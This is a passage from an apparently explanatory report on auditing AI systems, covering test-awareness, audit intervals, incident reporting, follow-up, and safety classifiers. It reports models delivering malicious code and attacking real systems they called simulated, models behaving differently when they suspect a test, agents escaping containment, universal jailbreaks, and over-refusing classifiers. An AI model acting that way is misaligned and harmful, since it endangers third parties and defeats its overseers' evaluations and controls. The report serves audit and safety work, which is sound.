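Even random attempts to get past a filter would eventually succeed. If each independent attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, 3,000 attempts give about a 95 per cent chance of at least one success, and software can send that many quickly. For deliberate misuse, the auditor should therefore report how much effort an attack took. "Four specialists found no way past the filter in 80 hours" gives readers a better idea of the filter's strength than a failure rate does, although a fifth specialist might have succeeded.

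### Models that recognise a test

A test predicts behaviour in use only if the system behaves similarly in both. The follow-up experiments in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) give reason to doubt that it does. Across 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, while three newer Anthropic models did so in at most 1 per cent.

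This looks like a great improvement, but the newer models also mentioned much more often that they might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model acts as people intend. Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the apparent improvement came from the newer models behaving better and how much from their recognising tests more often.

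Recognising a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it would be in use. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32 per cent of runs, but in 89 per cent its reasoning included a statement that the tool results were fabricated, compared with 24 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra might have acted differently if it had treated the targets as real.

Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence, even when the model recognises the test. In UK AISI's July incident, Mythos 5 described real people as simulated and attacked them. An auditor can't assume that a model outside the laboratory will correctly tell real situations from simulated ones. But a clean result deserves less weight if the model appeared to know that it was in a test.

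Counting only the suspicions a model writes down gives a minimum. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that, in about 29 per cent of transcripts from tests of Mythos Preview, an earlier model, tools for examining the model's internals found signs that it suspected it was being tested, though it had not written this down. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, suspicion rose sharply in tests of whether the model would resist a shutdown, which are among the most important for judging loss of control.

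Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it does not appear to expect to be observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that random samples of real use do not reveal new problems before they happen. Auditors probably need both methods. Real conversations show how a system handles common situations, while constructed tests are the only responsible way to examine rare and dangerous ones. For constructed tests, auditors should report how often the model mentioned being tested and give separate results for runs in which it did and did not.

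### Wording the conclusion

Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to follow a standard structure that covers scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. They also want each finding to include the conditions under which it remains valid, and to lapse automatically when an important condition no longer holds. This protects readers from relying on findings that configuration drift has made invalid.

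Suppose Fernhill's auditor checks the claim that the chatbot mentions a helpline whenever its classifier flags a message, and finds no failures in 3,000 varied tests. An overstated conclusion would be: "Fernhill's chatbot is safe for people in crisis." A sound one would be longer:

> Between 2 and 13 March, the chatbot on Fernhill's public website mentioned a helpline in its replies to all 3,000 test messages that the classifier flagged. If real flagged messages resemble these, the auditor is 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. This conclusion does not cover messages that the classifier misses, languages other than English, the employers' version or people who try to defeat the system. It lapses if Fernhill or its supplier changes the model, the instructions or the classifier.

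Fernhill may dislike the long version because it is hard to put in an advertisement. But a hospital deciding whether to recommend the chatbot would learn from the long version that it still needs to ask about missed messages. If the service flags 20,000 messages a year, the hospital can also work out from the result that up to about 20 replies a year could lack a helpline.

A conclusion should not attribute a belief or motive to a model without evidence beyond the model's own account. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation, and judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Anthropic then reran parts of the transcripts with clearer evidence that the targets were real, and Mythos 5 often continued anyway. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards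 continuing the task, and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. It would have been accurate in both months to report that the model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation.

When a test finds nothing, the report should explain what the method could have missed. UK AISI did this after finding no sabotage of safety research by three earlier Claude models. It called the result encouraging, but added that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that its tests might not catch this. Without that caveat, a reader might conclude that no further testing was necessary instead of asking for a different kind of test.

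## Repeating the audit and acting on its findings

An audit covers a system only during the weeks of testing, but people rely on its conclusion for much longer. The company and the auditor need to agree on when to repeat the audit and what would prompt an earlier one. They also need to make sure someone fixes the faults, because a second audit achieves little if it finds the same problems as the first.

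### Setting the interval

Several audit rules, including the Illinois law, set a fixed interval of one year, which suits some parts of a company better than others. Brundage and colleagues would base the frequency of each check on how quickly its subject changes. They suggest a thorough review once or twice a year for governance, safety culture and security arrangements, which usually change slowly. Training runs, releases and incidents can each prompt an extra review. Settings and patterns of use can change on any day, so they need automatic monitoring. The auditor should also consider how much harm a change could do, since a severe risk may deserve frequent attention even if it changes slowly.

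A rough calculation shows why more frequent audits cannot replace monitoring. Suppose Fernhill's health chatbot flags 20,000 messages a year as signs of crisis, and a faulty update removes the helpline from its replies. If the update is equally likely to arrive on any day, the fault will last, on average, half the interval between checks.

| Check | Average delay before someone finds the fault | Flagged messages affected |
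|---|---|---|
| Yearly audit | 6 months | 10,000 |
| Quarterly audit | 6 weeks | 2,500 |
| Weekly automatic check | 3.5 days | About 190 |
| Daily automatic check | 12 hours | About 27 |

These figures hold only if the check catches the fault and nobody complains first. Four audits a year would cost Fernhill far more than one and still leave thousands of people without a helpline number.

In this case, the automatic check can be a simple program that searches the reply to every flagged message for the helpline number and counts the replies that lack it. Fernhill's chatbot flags about 385 messages a week. If the true failure rate is 0.1 per cent, an alarm set at three failures in a week will go off by chance about once in three years. If an update raises the rate to 2 per cent, the alarm has about a 98 per cent chance of going off in the first week.

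Monitoring finds only the faults that somebody has defined. Software can't detect whether Fernhill's clinicians feel able to object to a rushed release, so the auditor still has to interview them every year or so.

Outside evaluators of frontier companies already follow a similar pattern. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists broad risk assessments in February to March and August to October 2026, and evaluations of single models, including GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. For evaluators who work inside a developer, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends detailed public reports at least every quarter. Such reports take more work than summaries and are more likely to expose confidential information or weaknesses, so publishing them quarterly makes more sense for a company that releases several powerful models a year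 than for Fernhill.

### Writing an expiry condition

If a conclusion is to lapse when conditions change, somebody has to track those conditions. Under what Brundage and colleagues call "live certification", the company keeps a current record of the facts supporting the certificate, and a material change to any of them suspends or downgrades the certificate until the auditor has reviewed it. There are precedents in other fields, such as aviation, where a company must apply to amend its approval if it changes in a way that no longer meets the requirements.

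Fernhill's auditor might expand the last sentence of the March conclusion like this:

> This conclusion applies to the model version, instructions and classifier settings recorded on 13 March. It expires after 12 months, or sooner if Fernhill or its supplier replaces the model, if Fernhill makes the classifier less sensitive or gives the chatbot a new tool, or if the chatbot fails to give a helpline in reply to three flagged messages in one week. Corrections to spelling or layout do not affect it. Fernhill must give the auditor ten working days' notice of a planned change and mark the public summary "under review" until the auditor has retested the chatbot.

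The hardest part is deciding how large a change in an AI system should require a new certificate, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has agreed on this. If every edit counted, the certificate would almost always be under review and readers would learn to ignore the warning. For changes that are neither clearly minor nor clearly major, such as a reworded instruction about medication, Fernhill could run a few hundred standard messages before and after the edit and call the auditor only if the results differ.

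If Fernhill's supplier refuses to give notice of model updates, the auditor should set a shorter expiry date. The weekly alarm gives some protection, but it covers only one kind of failure.

### When the trigger misses a serious incident

An audit that depends on events is only as good as its definition of an event. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, shows what can go wrong. The law requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. An analysis published by the California State Assembly lists the kinds of event that qualify, which are, in plainer terms:

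1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. As in the Illinois law, that means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour.

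Developers generally have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Goyal and colleagues attribute the gap to a definition based on death, injury and catastrophic risk outside an evaluation. The attack showed that OpenAI could not contain its own models during a test, and an auditor would want to examine that kind of failure before it injures someone.

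The state did pursue the matter by other means. California's attorney general opened an investigation in September and then served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, asked California in August to require developers to monitor models for break-ins during training and evaluation. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes an expert who thought the request might also help OpenAI by hindering its competitors.

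A reasonable argument for a narrow definition is that officials who receive thousands of reports about trivial faults may overlook a serious one. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) treat how to sort incident reports as one of California's main early decisions, and conclude that the state will need to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

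An audit contract can avoid much of this problem by basing the trigger for a new review on which control failed, whether or not anyone was harmed. The auditor might return whenever a system enters a computer it has no right to use, acts beyond its permissions or runs for more than an hour without a required safeguard. The company could log lesser events for the auditor to read every quarter. Under these terms, the Hugging Face attack would have triggered a review as soon as OpenAI discovered it.

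### Comparing two years

When the auditor returns, the company will want to know whether its system has improved. Suppose the first audit finds that Fernhill's chatbot leaves out the helpline in 1 per cent of replies to flagged messages. The auditor needs surprisingly many tests to find out whether the rate has since risen to 2 per cent.

The auditor first chooses two error rates. With a significance level of 5 per cent, the auditor will wrongly report a change about one time in 20 when the true rate is the same in both years. With a power of 80 per cent, the auditor will detect a real change of the chosen size four times out of five. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the failure rates in the two years, the number of independent tests needed in each audit is approximately:

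*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution's values for a 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power. For failure rates of 1 and 2 per cent, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.0001, or about 2,300 tests in each audit. The auditor would expect about 23 failures in the first year and 46 in the second.

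| Change in failure rate | Tests needed in each audit |
|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | About 200 |
| 5% to 10% | About 430 |
| 1% to 2% | About 2,300 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | About 23,500 |

With only 300 tests a year, the auditor would have less than a one-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 2 per cent. Fernhill would therefore learn almost nothing from a report of "no significant change". The first auditor should decide how many tests the second audit will need, because nobody can add tests to the first one later.

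Even with thousands of tests, overall failure rates from different years are not comparable if the auditor changes the mix of tests. Suppose the chatbot fails on 0.5 per cent of short messages and 3 per cent of long conversations in both years. In the first year, 80 per cent of the tests are short messages, so the overall failure rate is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3, or 1 per cent. In the second year, the auditor decides that long conversations matter more and makes them 60 per cent of the tests. The overall rate doubles to 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 3, or 2 per cent, although the chatbot behaves as it did before.

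The auditor still has to add new tests, because people find new ways to use and attack a system. Auditors usually keep a fixed set of tests for the comparison and report results from the new ones separately. If the grading method has changed, the auditor should also regrade the first year's replies with the new method.

The company may train its system to pass a fixed set of test messages. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's test messages without consent. They also suggest that auditors add "canary" data, distinctive text that can later reveal whether a model has trained on the tests. Fernhill cannot make that promise for its supplier, whose computers process every message, so its auditor should keep part of the fixed set unused until the second year. If the chatbot does much better on the old messages than on the unused ones, its training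 may have included the old ones.

### The Belfer Center study of companies' responses

How often companies act on outsiders' findings is harder to measure than a failure rate. Stephen Casper and three co-authors searched for public evidence of responses to frontier AI evaluations for *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which the Belfer Center published on 18 November 2026. They covered reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, and narrowed the findings in stages.

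| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings from tests of an identifiable model or developer, where the problem might be a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks | 211 |
| Findings that met the study's predefined criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings without a specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 (86.0%) |

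A measure counted as a response only if the company published it, it was specific, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company explicitly linked it to the finding. Only 25 of the 179 findings received such a response, leaving 86 per cent without one. That percentage covers only these 179 findings, not everything evaluators reported.

Governments did not do much better. The Belfer Center found evidence that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, only one of them through binding action.

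A company can fix a fault without meeting the study's standard. It may keep quiet because an announcement would show attackers where to look, or because the fix is part of a new model with hundreds of other changes. It may have found the fault itself and see no reason to credit an outsider, or it may have explained the repair privately to the evaluator. Companies also had little time to respond to findings from the summer of 2026 before the study appeared.

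If companies had fixed half of the 154 cases without announcing it, they would have acted on 102 of the 179 findings, or 57 per cent. The public record can't show whether the true figure is close to 14 per cent or much higher. It could also be lower than 14 per cent, because a company can announce a safeguard that does not work.

The study is therefore strong evidence that outsiders usually cannot check whether a company has acted, and weaker evidence that companies leave faults unrepaired. Casper had already supported stronger outside scrutiny as a contributor to the frontier auditing proposal by Brundage and colleagues. The lack of a public record is a problem whether or not companies repair faults. A hospital choosing a chatbot cannot rely on a repair it has no way to confirm, and the next auditor may spend days rediscovering a fault that the company fixed months ago. Belfer Center researchers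 compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that formal rules for response, repair and follow-up could make companies' behaviour more consistent.

### Two regimes of compulsory annual audit

New York City requires annual audits of hiring tools, and the European Union requires them of very large online platforms and search engines. Both requirements have been in force long enough to show some of what happens when auditing becomes routine, though neither covers frontier AI safety as a whole.

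#### New York City's Local Law 144

According to N'dure's *NYC Local Law 144*, employers that use certain automated tools to assess candidates or staff in New York City must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and give candidates at least ten business days' notice. The city has enforced Local Law 144 since 5 July 2023. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnic groups. The law sets no pass mark and does not require an employer to change a tool after a bad result, although other discrimination laws still apply.

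The early results were poor. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates on the websites of 391 employers. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers had broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does so. An employer with no published audit might have broken the law, used no such tool, or decided that the law did not apply.

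The city's enforcement agency did little to resolve this uncertainty. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 review. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies, found 17 possible breaches where the agency had found one, and made 13 recommendations. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that the agency handled complaints inconsistently, seldom looked for breaches on its own initiative and reviewed bias audits inadequately. The agency agreed to adopt most of the recommendations.

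Relying on complaints is a poor way to enforce this law, because applicants who never learn that software rejected them have no reason to complain. New York's experience shows that a legal duty to audit can exist for years without producing many audits that the public can read. So few audits are available that New York offers little evidence on whether a good annual audit reduces bias.

#### The EU's Digital Services Act

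The Digital Services Act requires each very large platform or search engine to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. At the end of 2024, 19 providers published the first round of reports, according to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025). If an auditor's opinion is not positive, the auditor must recommend improvements. The platform then has one month to adopt a report explaining how it will carry them out, or why it won't and any alternative measures it will take. The Belfer Center rarely found a comparable public reply to findings by AI evaluators.

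The second round appeared in late November 2025. KPMG (2026) found that the share of positive opinions rose from 72 per cent in the first round to 79 per cent in the second, while the share of negative opinions fell from 11 to 6 per cent. The rest were positive with comments. KPMG is an audit firm, so it has some interest in showing that audits work. It also found that several obligations caused difficulty in both years, including those on terms and conditions, handling reports of illegal content and publishing transparency reports.

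Platforms may have earned the better marks by fixing faults, but there are other possible reasons. The DSA Observatory notes that platforms defined some of the benchmarks for their own compliance. A platform can also change its auditor. According to the DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), FTI Consulting was more critical of X than other auditors were of their clients, even on duties that the European Commission was already investigating. X then hired BDO instead of working on FTI's recommendations. The change does not prove that X wanted a gentler opinion, but it makes the two years harder to compare because a new auditor may use different tests and standards.

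The risk assessments that platforms write themselves also show little progress. *The Digital Services Act*, a comparison by the European Partnership for Democracy and the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, found "no meaningful evolution" between the two rounds in how platforms addressed threats to elections and civic debate. Both groups campaign on these issues and had recommended changes after the first round.

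Solarova and Pecher (2026) wrote in January that little is known about whether the audits themselves make platforms comply. The EU's experience is still more encouraging than New York's, because auditors in the EU find faults every year and platforms have to answer them in writing. However, a written answer doesn't itself fix a fault, and neither regime requires the auditor to retest each fault soon after the company says it has fixed it.

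### A follow-up procedure

A company can add the missing steps in its own audit contract. Each finding needs an owner, who should be a named manager with the authority and budget to fix it. It also needs a deadline that reflects the possible harm, and a temporary measure if the repair will take longer than people can safely wait. Fernhill's list might look like this:

| Finding | Owner | Deadline | Retest |
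|---|---|---|---|
| The employers' version uses a less sensitive classifier setting | Head of product | 5 working days | New crisis messages in every version, and a count of false alarms |
| The classifier misses recent slang for self-harm | Clinical director | 8 weeks, with extra human review until then | Messages from clinicians who did not help with the repair |
| The supplier updates its model without notice | Head of purchasing | Contract renewal in September | A check that notice arrives before the next update |

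*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes a similar process for independent verification organisations. The company documents what it did and why, then sends this record to the verifier and to the body that oversees verifiers. The verifier retests the system in proportion to the problem and checks for related regressions, which are things the repair has made worse. For example, if Fernhill makes its classifier more sensitive, the chatbot may start showing a crisis helpline to people who ask about sleeping pills after an operation, and some of them may stop using the chatbot.

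The auditor should use new messages in the retest, because a company can easily repair a system for the exact examples in the report and leave similar ones unfixed. A retest with 50 tests cannot support as strong a conclusion as an original audit with 3,000. The auditor should close a finding only after the system passes the retest. If Fernhill decides to accept a risk instead of repairing it, its board should record the reason and the date it will reconsider the decision.

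Fernhill and its supplier will sometimes share responsibility for a fault. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes giving each company the findings about its own system but not the other's confidential information. Fernhill would learn how the general-purpose model performs in its chatbot, and the supplier would learn which behaviour to correct.

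The last step is to publish the findings that remain unfixed. For each one, Fernhill could give a short description, the date the auditor reported it, the deadline for fixing it and any temporary measure. If details would help an attacker, Fernhill could name only the fault's type and severity until the repair is ready. The auditor should confirm that the list is complete and update it every quarter, with the number of deadlines Fernhill has missed. A hospital could then see, for example, that the chatbot still misses recent slang for self-harm, and warn its staff not to rely on it with teenagers.

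## Using specialised classifiers to keep out one risk area

When an audit finds that a system answers dangerous requests in one well-defined risk area, developers usually respond by adding a safety classifier. Most safety classifiers screen conversations with a system already in use, but developers can also use them to keep dangerous knowledge out of a new model's training data.

### Making and running a classifier

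*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic began building a classifier by writing a "constitution" for chemical weapons, a plain-language list of what to block and what to allow. For example, it blocks help with purifying restricted chemicals but allows explanations of high-school chemistry. The list of allowed content is essential because it keeps the classifier from refusing too many harmless questions.

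Requests that could serve either harmful or legitimate purposes are the hardest to sort. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk work that both attackers and professional testers do, lower-risk work that mostly helps defenders, and benign work such as fixing a known flaw. It intends its public Claude Fable 5 model to block all high-risk work, although security professionals do this work every day with permission.

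The developer then needs thousands of labelled examples. Sharma and colleagues had a helpful-only model write requests and answers for every category in the constitution. They translated and paraphrased these examples, rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks, and added harmless requests from contractors. The labels follow from the rules, so a badly written rule can mislabel a whole category. A specialist should therefore read a sample before training starts.

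The developer usually makes the classifier by training an existing language model further on these examples. A classifier that checks answers has to work while the answer is still appearing on the user's screen. After each word or part of a word, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

A lower threshold also interrupts more harmless conversations, so Sharma and colleagues tried many thresholds and kept those that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms. One limit allowed the false-alarm rate to rise by no more than 0.5 percentage points on a collection of real multi-turn conversations. For Fable 5, Anthropic chose a much lower threshold than before so that the system would also block requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls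 these requests a "safety margin".

A classifier can check the request before it reaches the main model, the answer before it reaches the user, or both. In a sample of prompts from Anthropic's red teaming, about 14 per cent of attacks succeeded against a model with safety training alone. An input classifier reduced this to 2 per cent, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5 per cent. The classifier also needs to check whatever else the model reads. Anthropic says the checks on its Opus 5 models cover files, search results and stored memory as well as the user's message. When a classifier flags something, the system can refuse, alert a person or, as with Fable 5, pass the request to a less capable model.

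After release, the developer monitors the classifier's errors and retrains it. In June 2026, after Amazon researchers reported a way round Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. The biology classifier was initially too restrictive, blocking almost all biology questions when Fable 5 launched. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic rewrote the rules, rebuilt the training data and retrained the classifier, which reduced biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85 per cent in its tests.

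Each of these figures describes only one kind of error. The 99 per cent applies to a technique Anthropic already knew. The 85 per cent shows that users were interrupted less often, but not how many dangerous requests the new version misses. Anthropic says it verified that the classifier still generally responds to harmful and dual-use content, but it gives no rate. An auditor should ask for the share of harmful requests missed and the share of harmless ones flagged, both measured on the same version at the same threshold.

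### Why rare harm produces so many false alarms

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 (1 in 100,000) are harmful. A classifier that detects 95 per cent of the harmful requests catches 95 and misses 5. If it also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless requests, it produces about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1 in 100 of its flags are correct.

With *b* as the share of requests that are harmful (the base rate), *d* as the detection rate and *f* as the false-alarm rate, the calculation is:

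share of flags that are correct = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The same classifier looks very different at other base rates:

| Harmful requests | Caught, out of 10 million requests | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95,000 | 9,900 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,500 | 9,990 | 49% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 95 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 9 or 10 | About 10,000 | 0.1% |

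Developers often test classifiers on collections with a large share of harmful examples, so a product can do very well in a test and still be wrong about nearly everyone it stops in use. Better detection hardly helps, because even if the classifier caught all 100 harmful requests, the share of correct flags would still be about 1 per cent. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 per cent would raise that share to almost 9 per cent.

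How much this matters depends on what happens after a flag. If staff spent two minutes on each of the 10,095 flags, they would need about 340 hours. If the system refused every flagged request, about 10,000 harmless requests would go unanswered. Fernhill can set a much lower threshold for its self-harm classifier than a developer screening for weapons can, because people in distress are a larger share of a health chatbot's users than would-be weapon makers are of a general chatbot's, and a false alarm only shows someone a helpline number they don't need.

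Using a larger classifier to check the requests that a cheap one flags removes many of the false alarms. Suppose the cheap classifier is set to be very sensitive and flags 99 of the 100 harmful requests and 5 per cent of the harmless ones, or about 500,000 requests in total. If the larger classifier confirms 95 of the 99 harmful requests and wrongly confirms 0.2 per cent of the harmless ones it checks, the system still catches 95 harmful requests, with about 1,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. If the larger classifier costs 100 times as much per request, using both costs about 6 per cent as much as running the larger one on every request, with 1 per cent going to the cheap classifier and 5 per cent to the larger one.

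*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this two-stage approach to a 2001 system for finding objects in images, in which a first step that took little computation discarded most of the picture and left the doubtful parts for closer inspection. The approach works only if the two checks make different mistakes. A second classifier that misclassifies the same harmless questions as the first would confirm most of the false alarms.

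### Constitutional Classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions of their system, whose results are easily confused. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get the prototype to answer ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that works on the great majority of dangerous questions in a field. But the prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, so no company could have sold it.

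The improved version refused far fewer ordinary requests and needed much less computing power than the earlier one, and it was tested mainly against automated attacks. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts fell from 86 per cent without classifiers to 4.4 per cent with them. With the classifiers, refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, a change that was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and the computing power needed rose by 23.7 per cent.

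Anthropic then let the public attack a guarded model for a week in February 2025, and 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to break it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did by the end, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. The participants had an advantage over real attackers, because an automatic grader told them whether each answer was good enough. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas it could update them in a live product.

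The 2025 design judged requests and answers separately, so it could miss harm that is clear only when both are read together. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced it with an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the request. This was more robust but needed 50 per cent more computation, so they put a less demanding classifier in front of it. In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the main model's activations. The main model produces these activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation.

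If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier reads the exchange and the system combines the two results:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

A two-step system needs its steps to make different errors, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of the probe and the separate classifier were less similar than those of two separate classifiers. In a month of trials on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to the second step, and the system flagged 0.05 per cent of all exchanges. According to Anthropic, the system adds roughly 1 per cent to the computation required.

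| System | Computing cost of safeguards (2025 design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found by red teams | Share of traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-step version | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

A serious weakness means an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions. The fall in cost is large enough to be convincing, but the gain in robustness is less certain because red teams found so few weaknesses. At the 2025 design's rate, they would have found between three and four on average in 198,000 queries, and would have found one or none about 12 per cent of the time by chance. The classifiers also protected different Claude models in different tests, and Anthropic changed the questions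 and rewards between some tests.

Anthropic describes the refusal rate as 87 per cent lower than the original system's, comparing 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 percentage points measured in 2025. When Cunningham and colleagues measured the 2025 design again for their own comparison, it refused 0.073 per cent of traffic, which makes the reduction about a third. The two-step version without the probe refused less than the final version.

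No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours. Experts working outside the reward programme found some for the two-step version, although this took substantial effort and automated tools. A company that relies on such a classifier should therefore expect someone to defeat it eventually and have a plan for retraining it quickly.

### Specialised and general classifiers on unfamiliar data

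Instead of training a classifier, a company can ask a general-purpose model whether each message is harmful. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) found that general-purpose models given a very simple instruction consistently outperformed specialised commercial products. A larger comparison has since complicated that result.

In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers, largely on examples they had prepared themselves and tried to make unfamiliar to the systems. In an early run, a small Mistral model scored about 97 per cent. The researchers suspected it was recognising the style of another Mistral model, which had written some of the examples. After they paraphrased those examples, its score fell to 94 per cent, while the other systems' scores did not change much.

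The best specialised classifier detected 94.9 per cent of plainly worded harmful requests and the best general model 93.5 per cent, which was not a significant difference. The specialised classifiers were typically about five times as fast. General models usually detected more of the disguised harmful requests. They also flagged far fewer harmless requests that looked like attacks, with a median of 14.2 per cent, compared with 50.4 per cent for the specialised classifiers. Waibl and colleagues suggest that many specialised classifiers react to the unusual form of a message rather than to its purpose.

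Two specialised products clearly outperformed general models at detecting prompt injection, hidden text meant to take control of a model. One caught 92.1 per cent of injections with 0.3 per cent false alarms, while no general model caught more than 69.2 per cent. The general models were at a disadvantage because the researchers had asked them to look for harm, not injection.

A buyer should be careful with the lowest false-alarm rates. The best specialised classifier for plain requests flagged none of the 300 harmless examples. By the 3/*n* rule, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 per cent, or 100,000 false alarms in 10 million requests. The researchers repeated the test five times, but using the same examples each time does not narrow the range much.

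Most of the specialised systems in that comparison cover many kinds of harm. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained five small, narrower classifiers, each for one group of risks, such as cybersecurity or physical harm, and a "router" that sends each conversation to the relevant classifiers. They compared this system with single classifiers that covered everything, using F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of unsafe conversations caught with the share of flags that are correct.

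The five specialists with their largest router scored 91.5 on conversations from familiar sources. They scored 66.3 on sources held out of training, so they were not noticeably better at detecting harm there than the best single classifier, which scored 66.1. They were better at naming the type of harm in these unfamiliar conversations (53.0 against 46.4), which helps when different harms need different responses, such as offering one user a helpline and refusing another's request for malware.

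Training a classifier on a narrow field can also make it less accurate outside that field. In *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), training a classifier only on formal compliance examples reduced its accuracy on an unfamiliar Chinese-language safety test from 60.33 to 56.81 per cent. Accuracy fell most on everyday abusive language, which looked nothing like the training examples.

Biology provides the best case for a specialised classifier. A general safety model can assess an answer in English but cannot reliably tell whether a string of letters describes a dangerous protein. Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, gave 32 language models 631 requests to design toxins and used biological software to screen the results. The share of answers that the software judged plausible and toxic ranged from zero to 50.7 per cent. General-purpose safeguards were largely inadequate, but a small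 classifier built on a biomedical language model cut the share to 0.5 per cent or less for every model. Quan and colleagues made none of the proteins in a laboratory, so these figures are a warning sign, not a measure of real harm. They also tested the classifier on their own benchmark, so the results are weaker evidence of how well it would handle requests from other sources.

Together, these results favour using a small specialist model as a fast first check, at least where the subject has its own technical language, and a capable general model to check whatever the specialist flags. Before buying either model, a company should test it on its own traffic, including harmless messages that resemble dangerous ones.

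### Removing a subject from the training data

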